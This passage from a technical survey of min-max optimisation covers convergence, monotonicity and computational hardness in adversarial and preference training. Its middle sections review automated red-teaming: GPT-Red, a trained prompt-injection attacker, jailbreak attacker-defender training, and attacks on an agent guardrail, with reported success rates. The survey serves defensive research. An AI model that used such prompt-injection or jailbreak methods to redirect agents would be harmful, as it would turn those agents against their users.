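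Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse gradient training directly in the parameters. They prove that the last iterate of one-step self-play converges if the parametrisation meets several conditions. The main one is a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, under which a policy far from being a best reply to itself must have a large gradient. The proof also requires βm ≥ G², where m is the constant in that inequality and G bounds how fast the policy changes with its parameters.

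The last condition requires a large β. Near the equilibrium of the 0.9 cycle, m is β/3 and G is about 0.54, so β would have to be at least 0.94. At that strength, a response that wins 90% of the time against the current policy gets only about 1.5 times the odds of one that wins 50%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since small enough steps converge locally even at β = 0.01.

Tiapkin and colleagues remove it by adding a second KL penalty, centred on a recent policy. They approximately solve the game with both penalties, move the centre to the resulting policy, and repeat. The extra penalty stabilises each round without shifting the final equilibrium. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a running average of the weights as the centre. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise says that last-iterate convergence in NLHF requires conservative updates.

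The convergence proof for this method still assumes a well-behaved parametrisation. It holds for softmax scores without prompts, and for some richer classes up to an approximation error. For a general network, an equilibrium may not exist, or may not be unique. For example, if a network could only give the same answer every time, whether A, B or C, the 0.9 cycle would have no equilibrium, because each of those policies loses to another.

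RLHF and NLHF can also have different solutions when preferences contain no cycle, if the set of policies is restricted. Munos and colleagues give answers A, B and C the Bradley-Terry rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and require the policy to give A twice as often as B. RLHF then chooses the mixture of 2/3 A and 1/3 B, which has a higher average reward than C. NLHF chooses C, which beats that mixture 50 times in 99.

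Their summarisation experiment suggests that real training runs can also miss much simpler targets. One model was trained only to beat the starting model, and a separate AI judge preferred it to the starting model 94.3% of the time. A model trained by Nash-MD-PG against an opponent that changed during training reached 98.2%, though beating the starting model was not its only aim. Either the first run did not reach the best reply to the starting model, or the judge's preferences differed from those used in training.

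## Are the objectives of real neural networks monotone?

For tabular policies, checking monotonicity means calculating with probabilities. But training a neural network changes its weights, so the guarantees for extragradient and optimistic methods require F to be monotone as a function of the weights. F is provably not monotone over the whole weight space for any network that benefits from having more than one distinct unit per layer.

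### Solutions come in permuted copies

Take a hidden layer with m units that passes on the sum

a₁σ(w₁·u) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·u),

where u is the layer's input, σ is an activation function such as ReLU, and wⱼ and aⱼ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit j. Exchanging two units along with their weights only reorders the sum, so if (x*, y*) is a solution, exchanging two units in x* gives another. A layer of ten different units has 10! orderings, about 3.6 million.

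The solutions of a monotone problem form a convex set, so the point halfway between two copies that differ by exchanging two units would also have to be a solution. At that point the two units have the same weights and compute the same thing, so the layer has in effect lost a unit. Averaging over all the orderings gives every unit the average weights w̄ and ā, and the layer then outputs mā·σ(w̄·u), which a single unit could compute. If F were monotone, a network with only one distinct unit in each hidden layer would be as good as any other.

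Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of a number u as σ(u) + σ(−u). Suppose an opponent chooses −1, 0 or 1 as the input and the loss is the squared error. Both orderings of the units have zero loss for every input. Averaging the weights of the two orderings makes both incoming weights zero, so the output is always 0 and the opponent can force a loss of 1. A single ReLU unit could not reach zero loss on all three inputs, even with added constants, because its output never switches from falling to rising as u increases.

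The argument also works for games that aren't zero-sum. If F is monotone, comparing points that differ only in one player's weights shows that the player's loss is convex in those weights, so averaging equally good copies could never raise the loss.

Neither KL regularisation nor a squared penalty on the weights gets around this, because both treat all the copies alike. If such a penalty made F strongly monotone, exchanging two units would have to leave the only solution unchanged, so all the units in a layer would be identical. (A penalty on the distance from particular starting weights does escape the argument, because the copies lie at different distances from the start.)

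The argument can't rule out that F is monotone in a small region around one trained network. Fine-tuning often stays in such a region, so the curvature there matters.

### Averages of trained networks

Researchers measure the damage from averaging two networks A and B by the *loss barrier*, which *BUMP* (2026) defines as

max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − (L(A) + L(B))/2.

For a convex loss, the barrier between two equally good networks is zero. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that this barrier can be arbitrarily large for many networks. The proof uses a different symmetry, in which multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged. If the product of two weights should equal 1, then (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are both exact solutions. Halfway between them, both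 weights are 5.05 and their product is 25.5. For (100, 0.01) and (0.01, 100), the product at the midpoint is about 2,500.

Trained networks can look much closer to convex than this. *BUMP* recounts that Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one trained network to match another's and found essentially no loss barrier between them. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that, even without reordering, the average of two networks steadily improves as the networks are made wider, until it performs as well as the originals.

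Those results concern averages of two networks. Repeatedly averaging reordered copies of a network eventually makes all the units in a layer identical, so if the network needs its full width, the loss must rise at some point in the process. Low-loss curves between independently trained networks, which *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) traces back to Draxler, Garipov and their colleagues, show that good solutions are connected. They don't establish convexity either, because that would require the loss to stay low along the straight line between the networks.

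### What this leaves open about behaviour

All the permuted copies behave identically, so we cannot tell from them whether the trained behaviour is unique. For example, the KL-regularised preference game in the previous section has exactly one equilibrium policy, even though many settings of a network's weights may compute it.

Another example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial data, such as images, and a discriminator tries to tell it from real data. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, recall that if both networks can represent any function, the game has a unique Nash equilibrium, where the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator outputs zero everywhere on that data. So a game can have a single solution in terms of what the networks compute,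 while F is not monotone in their weights. The convergence theorems for monotone F then don't apply, and any guarantee has to rely on some other property of the game.

### The attacker's curvature in image classification

In adversarial training of image classifiers, monotonicity also fails on the attacker's side. It requires the loss to be concave in the change δ to the image, but for the standard combination of a ReLU network and cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to several classes), the loss curves upward.

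Let pᵢ be the probability the network gives to class i, and let sᵢ be the rate at which the score of class i changes as δ moves in some direction. Between the kinks of the network, the second derivative of the loss in that direction is

Σ pᵢsᵢ² − (Σ pᵢsᵢ)².

This is the variance of the rates sᵢ under the probabilities pᵢ, so it is never negative. For example, if two classes have probabilities of 90% and 10%, raising one score at rate 1 while holding the other fixed gives a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves the general result for almost every input, and *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives the matrix form of the formula.

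Monotonicity would require this number to be zero or less in every direction, which happens only where no small change to the image affects the predicted probabilities. A useful classifier can't be like that everywhere. However, the rank of the matrix of second derivatives is at most the number of classes, so for CIFAR-10 the loss curves in at most ten of the 3,072 independent directions. The loss isn't convex in the image either, because it can bend downwards at a kink.

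### What a Jacobian can show

The permutation argument concerns the whole weight space. To find out what happens near a trained model, researchers measure the Jacobian J of the game operator F there. If F is zero at z* and the steps are very small, plain gradient training near z* changes the error z − z* at the rate −J(z − z*). For an eigenvalue a + bi of J, some component of the error shrinks at rate a while rotating at rate b. If a is negative, that component grows.

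Rotation is easy to mistake for a failure of monotonicity. The table lists what different observations at such a point imply.

| Observation | Can F be monotone? | Can the point be a local Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| J has eigenvalues with large imaginary parts | yes | yes |
| J has an eigenvalue with a negative real part | no | only if the game isn't zero-sum |
| One player's loss curves downwards in some direction of its own weights | no | no |

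Stability doesn't establish monotonicity. Consider

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 3xy − y²,

for which J has rows (−1, 3) and (−3, 2) and eigenvalues of about 0.5 ± 2.6i. Plain simultaneous training converges to (0, 0) for any step size below 1/7. Yet with y fixed at 0, f is −x²/2, so the minimiser is at the top of a hill and any move would lower its loss. Training stays there because y responds to every such move and pushes x back. The point is stable, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, and F is not monotone.

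### Measurements on GANs

Direct measurements began with GANs. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) trained a small GAN on two-dimensional points from eight tight clusters around a circle. Each network had four hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. Plain simultaneous training jumped between the clusters and hadn't converged after 20,000 steps. With an added penalty on the squared length of F, the same networks moved smoothly to the target distribution. At the end of the penalized run, most eigenvalues of the original game's Jacobian were very close to the imaginary axis.

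This explains why the plain method fails, since it needs tiny steps when rotation is strong and curvature is weak, as in the xy game with a small penalty. But it is not evidence against monotonicity, because the xy game without a penalty is monotone and also has imaginary eigenvalues, ±i.

Mescheder and colleagues' 2018 paper reduced the problem to two numbers. In its *Dirac-GAN*, all the real data sit at 0, the generator outputs a number θ, and the discriminator is a line with slope ψ. The loss is h(ψθ) plus a constant, for some function h. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the eigenvalues are ±h′(0)i. They prove that training with infinitely small steps keeps θ² + ψ² constant, so the players circle forever, and that finite simultaneous steps move them outwards.

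Whether the Dirac-GAN is monotone depends on h. With h(t) = t, it is the xy game, which is monotone. The original GAN loss uses h(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is concave, so the generator's loss is concave in θ wherever ψ isn't zero, and F is not monotone. In both cases, the Jacobian at the equilibrium has purely imaginary eigenvalues and the curvature there is zero. Measuring the Jacobian at one point can therefore show that F isn't monotone, but not that it is.

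Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for such a refutation in larger networks. They used three datasets:

- 10,000 numbers from a mixture of two normal distributions, with one hidden layer of 100 units in each network
- handwritten digits from MNIST, with convolutional networks
- CIFAR-10 images, with residual networks

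They trained GANs on each dataset with two common losses. The main results come from full-batch extragradient on the first dataset and from Adam with an extragradient step on the other two. The full Jacobian of such a network is too large to store, so they computed only its largest eigenvalues, using a routine that requires only Jacobian-vector products.

Nearly all the trained models had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, so the rotation in the toy games also occurs in practice. Most of the models ended training at stable points. A few had eigenvalues with negative real parts, which rules out monotonicity, and these models performed about as well as the stable ones.

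Measuring the curvature of each player's own loss gave a sharper result. In every setting, the generator ended at a saddle point of its loss, where it could have improved if the discriminator had stayed fixed. On CIFAR-10 with one of the losses, the discriminator also ended at a saddle point of its own loss. These models were therefore not at local Nash equilibria, and F was not monotone even close to them. They still generated good images, and Berard and colleagues question whether a GAN needs to reach a Nash equilibrium.

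These measurements are now mostly of historical interest because the networks were small and GANs are no longer the main way to generate images. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) estimates a Jacobian spectrum with newer tools, but again for a GAN. No comparable measurement from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist for adversarially trained classifiers or for language models trained against each other. Feng and Paudice came closest by tracking curvature in adversarially trained networks, but their measure can't detect downward curvature or rotation.

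### How to tell progress from cycling

Without Jacobians, the evidence on language models comes from how training progresses. The attack success rate against the current defender is nearly useless for judging whether the objective is monotone, although it is the obvious quantity to plot.

Suppose training produces attacker A1, then defender D1, then A2, D2, A3 and D3, and each new defender completely blocks the latest attacker. Training makes real progress if defenders can still block older attacks, but if they lose that ability, the attacker can eventually return to its first tactic. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for each pairing.

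| Attacker | Defenders remember: D1, D2, D3 | Defenders forget: D1, D2, D3 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 100 |
| A2 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 100 |
| A3 | 100, 100, 0 | 100, 100, 0 |

In both cases, the attack success rate against the current defender rises to 100% with each new attacker and falls to 0% with each new defender, so the training curves are identical. The cases differ only when old attackers play against later defenders. Telling them apart therefore requires saving checkpoints of both sides and playing every saved attacker against every saved defender.

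Testing against one fixed opponent takes less compute. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also tests each side against frozen initial opponents, because a defender's training reward keeps rising when its attacker has stalled. This test catches stalling but can miss cycling. In the table, for example, A2 and A3 both beat D1 even when defenders forget, so testing the attackers against D1 alone would not reveal the forgetting.

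When any two players can be matched against each other, cycles can be counted directly. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) had language models write programs for Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer, and counted triples in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Training each new program against the previous ten champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of cycles by 77%. The rules of Core War were the same in both cases, so the number of cycles depends partly on the training method.

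Attackers never play other attackers, so the corresponding sign is a reversal, where one attacker is stronger against some defenders and another is stronger against the rest. *FORK* (2026) tested every attacker against every version of a guardrail that protects an AI agent, and found such reversals. Averaged over all the attackers, attack success fell from 51.0% against the initial guardrail to 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two. The third of the four trained attackers was the strongest against these three guardrails, but the second was the strongest against the next one and the fourth against the last. This looks like early progress followed by specialisation. However, the tests used only 65 training cases, each worth 1.5 percentage points, so some of the reversals may be noise.

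### OpenAI's GPT-Red

The largest published run of this kind produced GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026. This attacker model specialises in prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page, e-mail or file makes an AI agent follow instructions that its user never gave. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5 with roughly as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. The attacker could edit only a limited part of the defender's input, could test drafts on the defender before submitting one, and received no reward for an attack that broke the rules.

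Much of the evidence about dynamics comes from controlled experiments on a narrower task, in which the defender has to keep following higher-priority instructions. The attacker was a model without refusal training, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5-series model. Attack success repeatedly fell and recovered. *GPT-Red* describes this as healthy learning, in which the defender learned to resist the current approach and the attacker then found a new one.

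The curve alone doesn't justify that description. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) reports a similar oscillation between teams of attackers and defenders in a simulated battle, and interprets it as an endless cycle of strategies and counter-strategies with no stable equilibrium. OpenAI's better evidence for progress is that later attacker checkpoints were almost uniformly better than earlier ones against every defender checkpoint, and that the defenders' robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily during training. The defenders also ended up more robust than ones trained against frozen attackers, including frozen attackers that could try out drafts.

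Other observations suggest that the attacker specialises. In preliminary runs with a single defender, it often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Training the attacker alone against a fixed defender made it do well against that defender and worse against others, so OpenAI moved to a varied population of defenders. In one test, OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found against each one on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

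OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest production model at the time. It trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held out the stronger half for testing, along with a dataset from each domain and all of agentic coding. Final robustness on these held-out tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. In scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from that competition. One had appeared to succeed, but a manual check overturned that result. Robustness to one class of direct attack rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

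These are large gains, but they don't show that GPT-5.6 is near an equilibrium. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. It could search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 during the test but hadn't been retrained against that model. The success rate under 4% is therefore a lower bound on what a best-responding attacker could achieve.

### Settled rewards and shrinking diversity

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft team tested AdvGRPO, a method in which the attacker and defender take turns training for ten steps each. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a 7-billion-parameter defender, both Qwen2.5 models, both rewards fluctuated and then settled after about 500 steps. The defender answered harmless questions helpfully throughout.

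During the same kind of training, the attacker narrowed to a few ways of framing a request. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports two attempts to prevent this. A bonus for randomness in the attacker's choice of words improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune. Another method stabilised that randomness but did not change the dominant strategy. Both methods act on individual tokens, and an attacker can keep varying its wording while repeating the same idea.

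The defender's results fit this account. Attack success fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest and from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a set of jailbreaks unlike those in training. Steady rewards may therefore mean only that the attacker has stopped exploring. Gradient training also converges in the (x − y)² game of the first section, but to the least robust choice available.

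An ablation with three random seeds per version gives some evidence about uniqueness. With the full method, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points between seeds. When the attacker was not trained in advance, the average was 32.1% and the standard deviation was 16.9 points. If training always reached the same solution, the seeds should agree much more closely. But these runs stopped after 300 steps, and the rewards took about 500 to settle in the longer run, so the spread may come from unfinished training rather than from several solutions.

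An attacker's success rate can also rise while the quality of its attacks falls. Over three rounds of attacker-defender training in *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's average success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, while the successful responses became less convincing, with their average score falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. Which side appears to be winning therefore depends on the measure.

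### Nine rounds of Go

The clearest published grid comes from the board game Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) started with a defender, KataGo, which plays far better than any human, and an attacker that beats KataGo by exploiting a blind spot but loses to amateurs. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off, then trained the attacker against the new defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

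With a modest amount of search per move, each defender usually beat every earlier attacker, and attackers also did well against earlier defenders. This matches the pattern in the left column of the table above, with no sign of cycling.

The final defender was still easy to exploit. The last attacker won 42% of games against it even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker, trained without access to any of the intermediate defenders and with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. If colours are split evenly, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half its games against any opponent, so at 512 positions the defender was at least 31 percentage points short of equilibrium play. Most of the reliable attacks exploited variants of the same general weakness,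 and the defender had learned to handle each variant without learning what they had in common.

Three of the intermediate defenders looked unusually robust because their own attackers did poorly against them. The ninth attacker beat them all, which led Tseng and colleagues to conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck. In other training curves too, a dip in attack success can reflect a bad attacker as easily as a good defender. The window of games the defenders trained on was long enough to include all previous rounds, which explains their memory.

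### Why neither pattern settles monotonicity

The reversals in the guardrail grid and the attacks that failed to transfer hint at cycling, while GPT-Red's improving attackers and the Go grid suggest progress. None of this evidence shows whether F is monotone.

Training can cycle even when the game is monotone. Alternating gradient steps cycle forever in the xy game, and Balcan and colleagues found that alternating full retraining can flip a classifier's weights indefinitely even when the game is convex-concave. In both cases the method causes the cycling, and a different method reaches the solution. Training can also progress smoothly without monotonicity, as on the function x²/2 − 2cos x, and AdvGame's tabular equilibrium is easy to compute although its operator can be non-monotone.

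A grid of attack success rates between checkpoints cannot reveal a violation of monotonicity. If each side picks one of its checkpoints at random, the expected attack success is linear in each side's probabilities, so the game between these mixtures is monotone whatever numbers the grid contains. The convergence theorems concern gradients with respect to the weights, which the grid does not measure.

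A more direct test is possible with the checkpoints that developers already save. For two saved pairs of models z and z′, compute both players' gradients at each and check the sign of

(F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′).

A negative value proves that F is not monotone in any convex region containing both pairs. The test needs no second derivatives, and its value is unbiased if the gradient estimates are unbiased and come from fresh batches. None of the reports on GPT-Red, AdvGRPO or the Go programs includes this value.

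## What can still be guaranteed when the objective is not monotone?

If f is smooth and the players choose from bounded convex sets, a first-order equilibrium exists even without monotonicity. But several proofs from 2026 show that, in the worst case, no practical method can find one. A convergence guarantee therefore requires either some other property of the objective or a weaker goal than an equilibrium against a perfect opponent.

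### The worst case

Finding a first-order equilibrium is a search problem that always has an answer, and anyone can check a proposed answer by computing the gradients. The class PPAD contains search problems that always have an answer for the same reason that the End-of-the-Line puzzle does.

The End-of-the-Line problem has 2ᴺ points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so the points form separate lines and loops. Two short programs give the next and the previous point. We know one point where a line starts, and the task is to find where that line ends, or any other end of a line. Following the line always works, but it can take about 2ᴺ steps, and nobody knows a method that is fast in general. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would also solve End-of-the-Line quickly.

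Ordinary minimisation is easier because the loss measures progress. Gradient descent lowers the loss at every step, and it needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations to make the gradient smaller than ε. In a min-max problem, one player lowers f while the other raises it, so f doesn't measure progress.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding first-order equilibria is PPAD-hard, but only when the players share a constraint, so that one player's move limits the other's. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, gave a simpler proof that shows what the constraint does. Take a vector field V whose variational inequality is hard to solve, and let

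f(x, y) = V(x)·(x − y).

If the constraint keeps x and y close together, both components of the game operator are approximately V(x), so an equilibrium of the game solves the hard problem. Without the constraint, x and y can move apart and the argument fails.

An attacker and a defender normally have separate sets of choices, so that result left the usual case open. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (February 2026) proved that the problem is hard even when each player chooses from their own box, [0, 1]ᵈ. The proof uses a game that imitates a logic circuit. A wire in the circuit carries a 1 if the two players' numbers for it are far apart, and a 0 if they are close. At any equilibrium, either the numbers follow the circuit's rules, which solves one PPAD-hard problem, or the players are close somewhere they should be apart, which solves a second PPAD-hard problem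 hidden in the objective. The problem remains hard even if 1/ε grows only polynomially with d.

*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves that any method that learns about f only by querying its values and gradients needs at least about 2 to the power dᶜ queries in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0. This holds without any unproved assumption, even if the method has unlimited computation between queries. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic objectives in which each variable appears in at most three terms, so the difficulty doesn't depend on f being complicated.

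The table summarises how the difficulty depends on the curvature of f and on the constraints.

| Objective | Separate sets | One convex set for the pair | Each player's limits depend on the other's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex in x, concave in y | fast | fast | PPAD-hard, even if f is linear in each |
| Concave in y only | polynomial in d and 1/ε | PPAD-hard, even if f is quadratic in x and linear in y | PPAD-hard |
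| Neither | PPAD-hard, even if f is quadratic | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

In October 2026, Kalavasis and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium is CLS-hard when each player controls a single number. CLS is the part of PPAD in which some quantity also measures progress, as the loss does in minimisation. With two numbers, a computer can find an equilibrium to accuracy ε by checking a grid of about 1/ε² points, so the hardness concerns high accuracy. A method whose running time grows polynomially with the number of correct digits would solve every problem in CLS quickly. In their construction, the equilibrium lies at the end of a narrow path across a square, and the method has to follow the path to find it.

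### What hardness means for a particular run

These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every smooth objective, but they don't imply that a particular training run will fail. The February construction, for example, uses 2⁶⁴m¹⁴κ²/ρ⁸ copies of some variables, where m and κ are the sizes of the two embedded problems and ρ is an accuracy. Even with all three set to 1, that is 1.8 × 10¹⁹ copies, and the required accuracy is about 7 × 10⁻⁴³. Such numbers are fine in a proof about growth rates, but they are little help in judging how hard a given neural network is to train.

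A developer can also check the outcome by computing the norm of F at the final model. If the norm is small and the weights are unconstrained, training has reached an approximate first-order equilibrium, even when the general problem is hard. If the norm stays large, the cause may be a poor step size rather than the difficulty of the problem.

The table also includes an easier case. If the objective is concave in the adversary's variables and the choices available to the adversary don't depend on the model's, training can find a first-order equilibrium in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, even when the model is a neural network. Worst-group RLHF, described earlier, is an example, because its adversary only chooses weights on groups of annotators and the objective is linear in those weights. A better policy may still exist elsewhere in the model's weight space.

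Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, study games with f(x, y) = −f(y, x), which include preference games once we subtract 1/2. If self-play starts both players at the same point and updates them simultaneously with the same rule, they stay equal, so any equilibrium they converge to has x = y. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for quadratic objectives. Unless PPAD problems are easy, no such rule, including simultaneous gradient steps, extragradient and the optimistic method, converges quickly on all these games. The tabular preference game is not subject to this hardness result because it is monotone.

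Testing for uniqueness is hard too. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether every approximate equilibrium of such a game is nearly symmetric or some equilibrium has x and y far apart. Swapping x and y in an equilibrium of the second kind gives another equilibrium, so it is never the only one.

### Minty conditions and negative comonotonicity

Monotonicity is a condition on F at every pair of points. The convergence proof for extragradient only tracks the distance to one solution z*, so it needs a much weaker condition. In the table, Δz is the difference between two points and ΔF is the difference between the values of F at those points.

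| Condition | Requirement | Must hold for |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | ΔF·Δz ≥ 0 | every pair of points |
| Minty | F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 | every z and one fixed z* |
| Negative comonotonicity | ΔF·Δz ≥ −ρ‖ΔF‖² | every pair of points |
| Weak Minty | F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖² | every z and one fixed z* |

Under the Minty condition, a small step along −F never leads away from z*, to first order. The weak Minty condition allows steps that lead away from z* but limits how directly they do so. Negative comonotonicity, also called co-hypomonotonicity, implies the weak Minty condition. This follows from setting one of the two points in the definition of negative comonotonicity to z*.

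Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, introduced the weak Minty condition and a method for it called EG+. It is extragradient with a long trial step and a shorter real step:

ẑ = z − γF(z)

z₊ = z − ωF(ẑ).

A short calculation shows why the two lengths should differ. Suppose F is L-Lipschitz and the players' choices are unconstrained. Expanding the squared distance after the real step gives

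‖z₊ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2ωF(ẑ)·(ẑ − z*) − 2ωγF(ẑ)·F(z) + ω²‖F(ẑ)‖².

The weak Minty condition at ẑ limits the second term to at most 2ωρ‖F(ẑ)‖². For the third term, the Lipschitz bound gives 2F(ẑ)·F(z) ≥ ‖F(ẑ)‖² + (1 − γ²L²)‖F(z)‖². If γ is at most 1/L, it follows that

‖z₊ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − ω(γ − 2ρ − ω)‖F(ẑ)‖².

The distance to z* therefore never grows if ω is below γ − 2ρ. The trial step must be longer than 2ρ to make up for the allowed violation, but no longer than 1/L, so this works only if ρ < 1/(2L). Summing the inequality over k steps shows that the smallest norm of F among the trial points falls at least as fast as 1/√k.

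Published limits differ by method. The table uses the definition of ρ above, but Diakonikolas and colleagues write the same condition with ρ/2. The second and third rows follow *Single-Call Stochastic Extragradient Methods for Structured Non-monotone Variational Inequalities* (Choudhury, Gorbunov and Loizou, 2023).

| Method | Evaluations of F per step | Proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| EG+, with γ = 1/L and ω = 1/(2L) | 2 | ρ < 1/(8L) |
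| Optimistic method with separate step sizes | 1 | ρ < 3/(8L) |
| Past extragradient, the two-step form of the optimistic method | 1 | ρ < 1/(2L) |
| Extragradient with a line search for γ | 2, plus the search | ρ < γ/2 |

The last row comes from *Escaping limit cycles* (2023). The paper also covers constrained problems and shows by counterexample that its range is tight. Its line search adapts γ to the curvature near the current point. Where F changes slowly, γ can be much longer than 1/L, so the method allows a larger ρ.

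These guarantees concern the best point seen so far rather than the final model. For negatively comonotone F, however, *Extragradient-Type Methods with O(1/k) Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Co-Hypomonotone Inclusions* (Tran-Dinh, 2023) proves that the last-iterate error of accelerated and anchored extragradient methods falls like 1/k, the same order as for monotone problems.

Noise is more of a problem. Choudhury and colleagues note that with constant step sizes, all the weak Minty results they list need batches that grow in proportion to the number of iterations, so ten times as many iterations require about 100 times as many samples.

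Neural networks also tend not to have a single Lipschitz constant L that holds for all weights. *Extragradient Method for (L₀, L₁)-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems* (2025) lets the Lipschitz bound grow with the norm of F and shortens the steps accordingly, but under the weak Minty condition its guarantee is only local. As of October 2026, *Extragradient and Past Extragradient Methods for (L₀, L₁)-Lipschitz Variational Inequalities* (2026) still listed the constrained version as future work.

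### A game where extragradient finds the wrong point

The regularised game from the second section, f = (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y², becomes non-monotone when μ is negative. With μ = −0.2,

f(x, y) = −0.1x² + xy + 0.1y² and F(x, y) = (−0.2x + y, −x − 0.2y).

F is zero only at (0, 0). Elsewhere F(z)·z = −0.2‖z‖² and ‖F(z)‖² = 1.04‖z‖², so the weak Minty condition holds with ρ = 0.2/1.04 ≈ 0.192. Since L = √1.04 ≈ 1.02, ρ is below the limit 1/(2L) ≈ 0.49 and the theory applies. The table compares three methods, each with a real step of 0.3 and a starting distance of 1.

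| Method | Trial step | Factor per step on squared distance | Squared distance after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | none | 1.214 | 48 |
| Ordinary extragradient | 0.3 | 1.061 | 3.3 |
| Extragradient with a long trial step | 0.9 | 0.808 | 0.014 |

Ordinary extragradient, with equal trial and real steps, diverges on this game for every step size. Lengthening only the trial step makes it converge.

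In this game, the training method provably converges to (0, 0), the only first-order equilibrium. But as the second section showed, 0 is each player's worst choice when the other stays at 0, and the game has no Nash equilibrium. Either player could gain without limit by moving away from 0 alone, so the duality gap at (0, 0) is infinite.

### What the limit is, and whether it is unique

This cannot happen at z* under the Minty condition with ρ = 0. If y is held at y* and x moves away from x* in a straight line, the condition implies that f never decreases, so x* is a best reply to y*. By the same argument, y* is a best reply to x*, so z* is a Nash equilibrium.

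Training may still stop at some other point. For example, suppose one player minimises a function with derivative x(x − 1)². Multiplying this derivative by x never gives a negative number, so x* = 0 satisfies the Minty condition, and it is the global minimum. But the derivative is also zero at x = 1. Gradient descent with small steps from x = 2 slows down and converges to 1, which isn't a local minimum. By contrast, the function x²/2 − 2cos x from the second section satisfies the Minty condition and its derivative is zero only at the minimum, so a method that finds a point with zero derivative has found the minimum.

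Negative comonotonicity gives a result closer to the monotone case. If ρ < 1/(2L), then for any γ between 2ρ and 1/L, the map that sends z to the point w with w + γF(w) = z never increases the distance between two points. Its fixed points are exactly the zeros of F, and the fixed points of such a map form a convex set. So, as in the monotone case, there is no solution, one solution or a continuum of solutions.

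The points that satisfy the Minty condition also form a convex set, because the condition is linear in z*. If a trained network satisfies it, so do its permuted copies and their average, in which all units in a layer are identical. Since every such point is a Nash equilibrium, the averaged network would be just as robust as the original. The Minty condition therefore fails over the whole weight space for any network that benefits from having more than one distinct unit per layer.

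This argument doesn't apply to a weak Minty condition with ρ above zero, because the condition's z* need not be a Nash equilibrium. The condition also doesn't have to hold everywhere. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that their proof uses it only within twice the starting distance from z*, which makes fine-tuning a more plausible application than training from scratch.

A developer can look for violations after a run by treating the final model as z* and computing −F(z)·(z − z*)/‖F(z)‖² at saved checkpoints. The largest value is a lower bound on the ρ needed for that z*. If it exceeds 1/(2L), the theorem cannot be used to explain the run's convergence. A smaller value does not prove that the condition holds at points the run never visited.

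### Convexity hidden behind the weights

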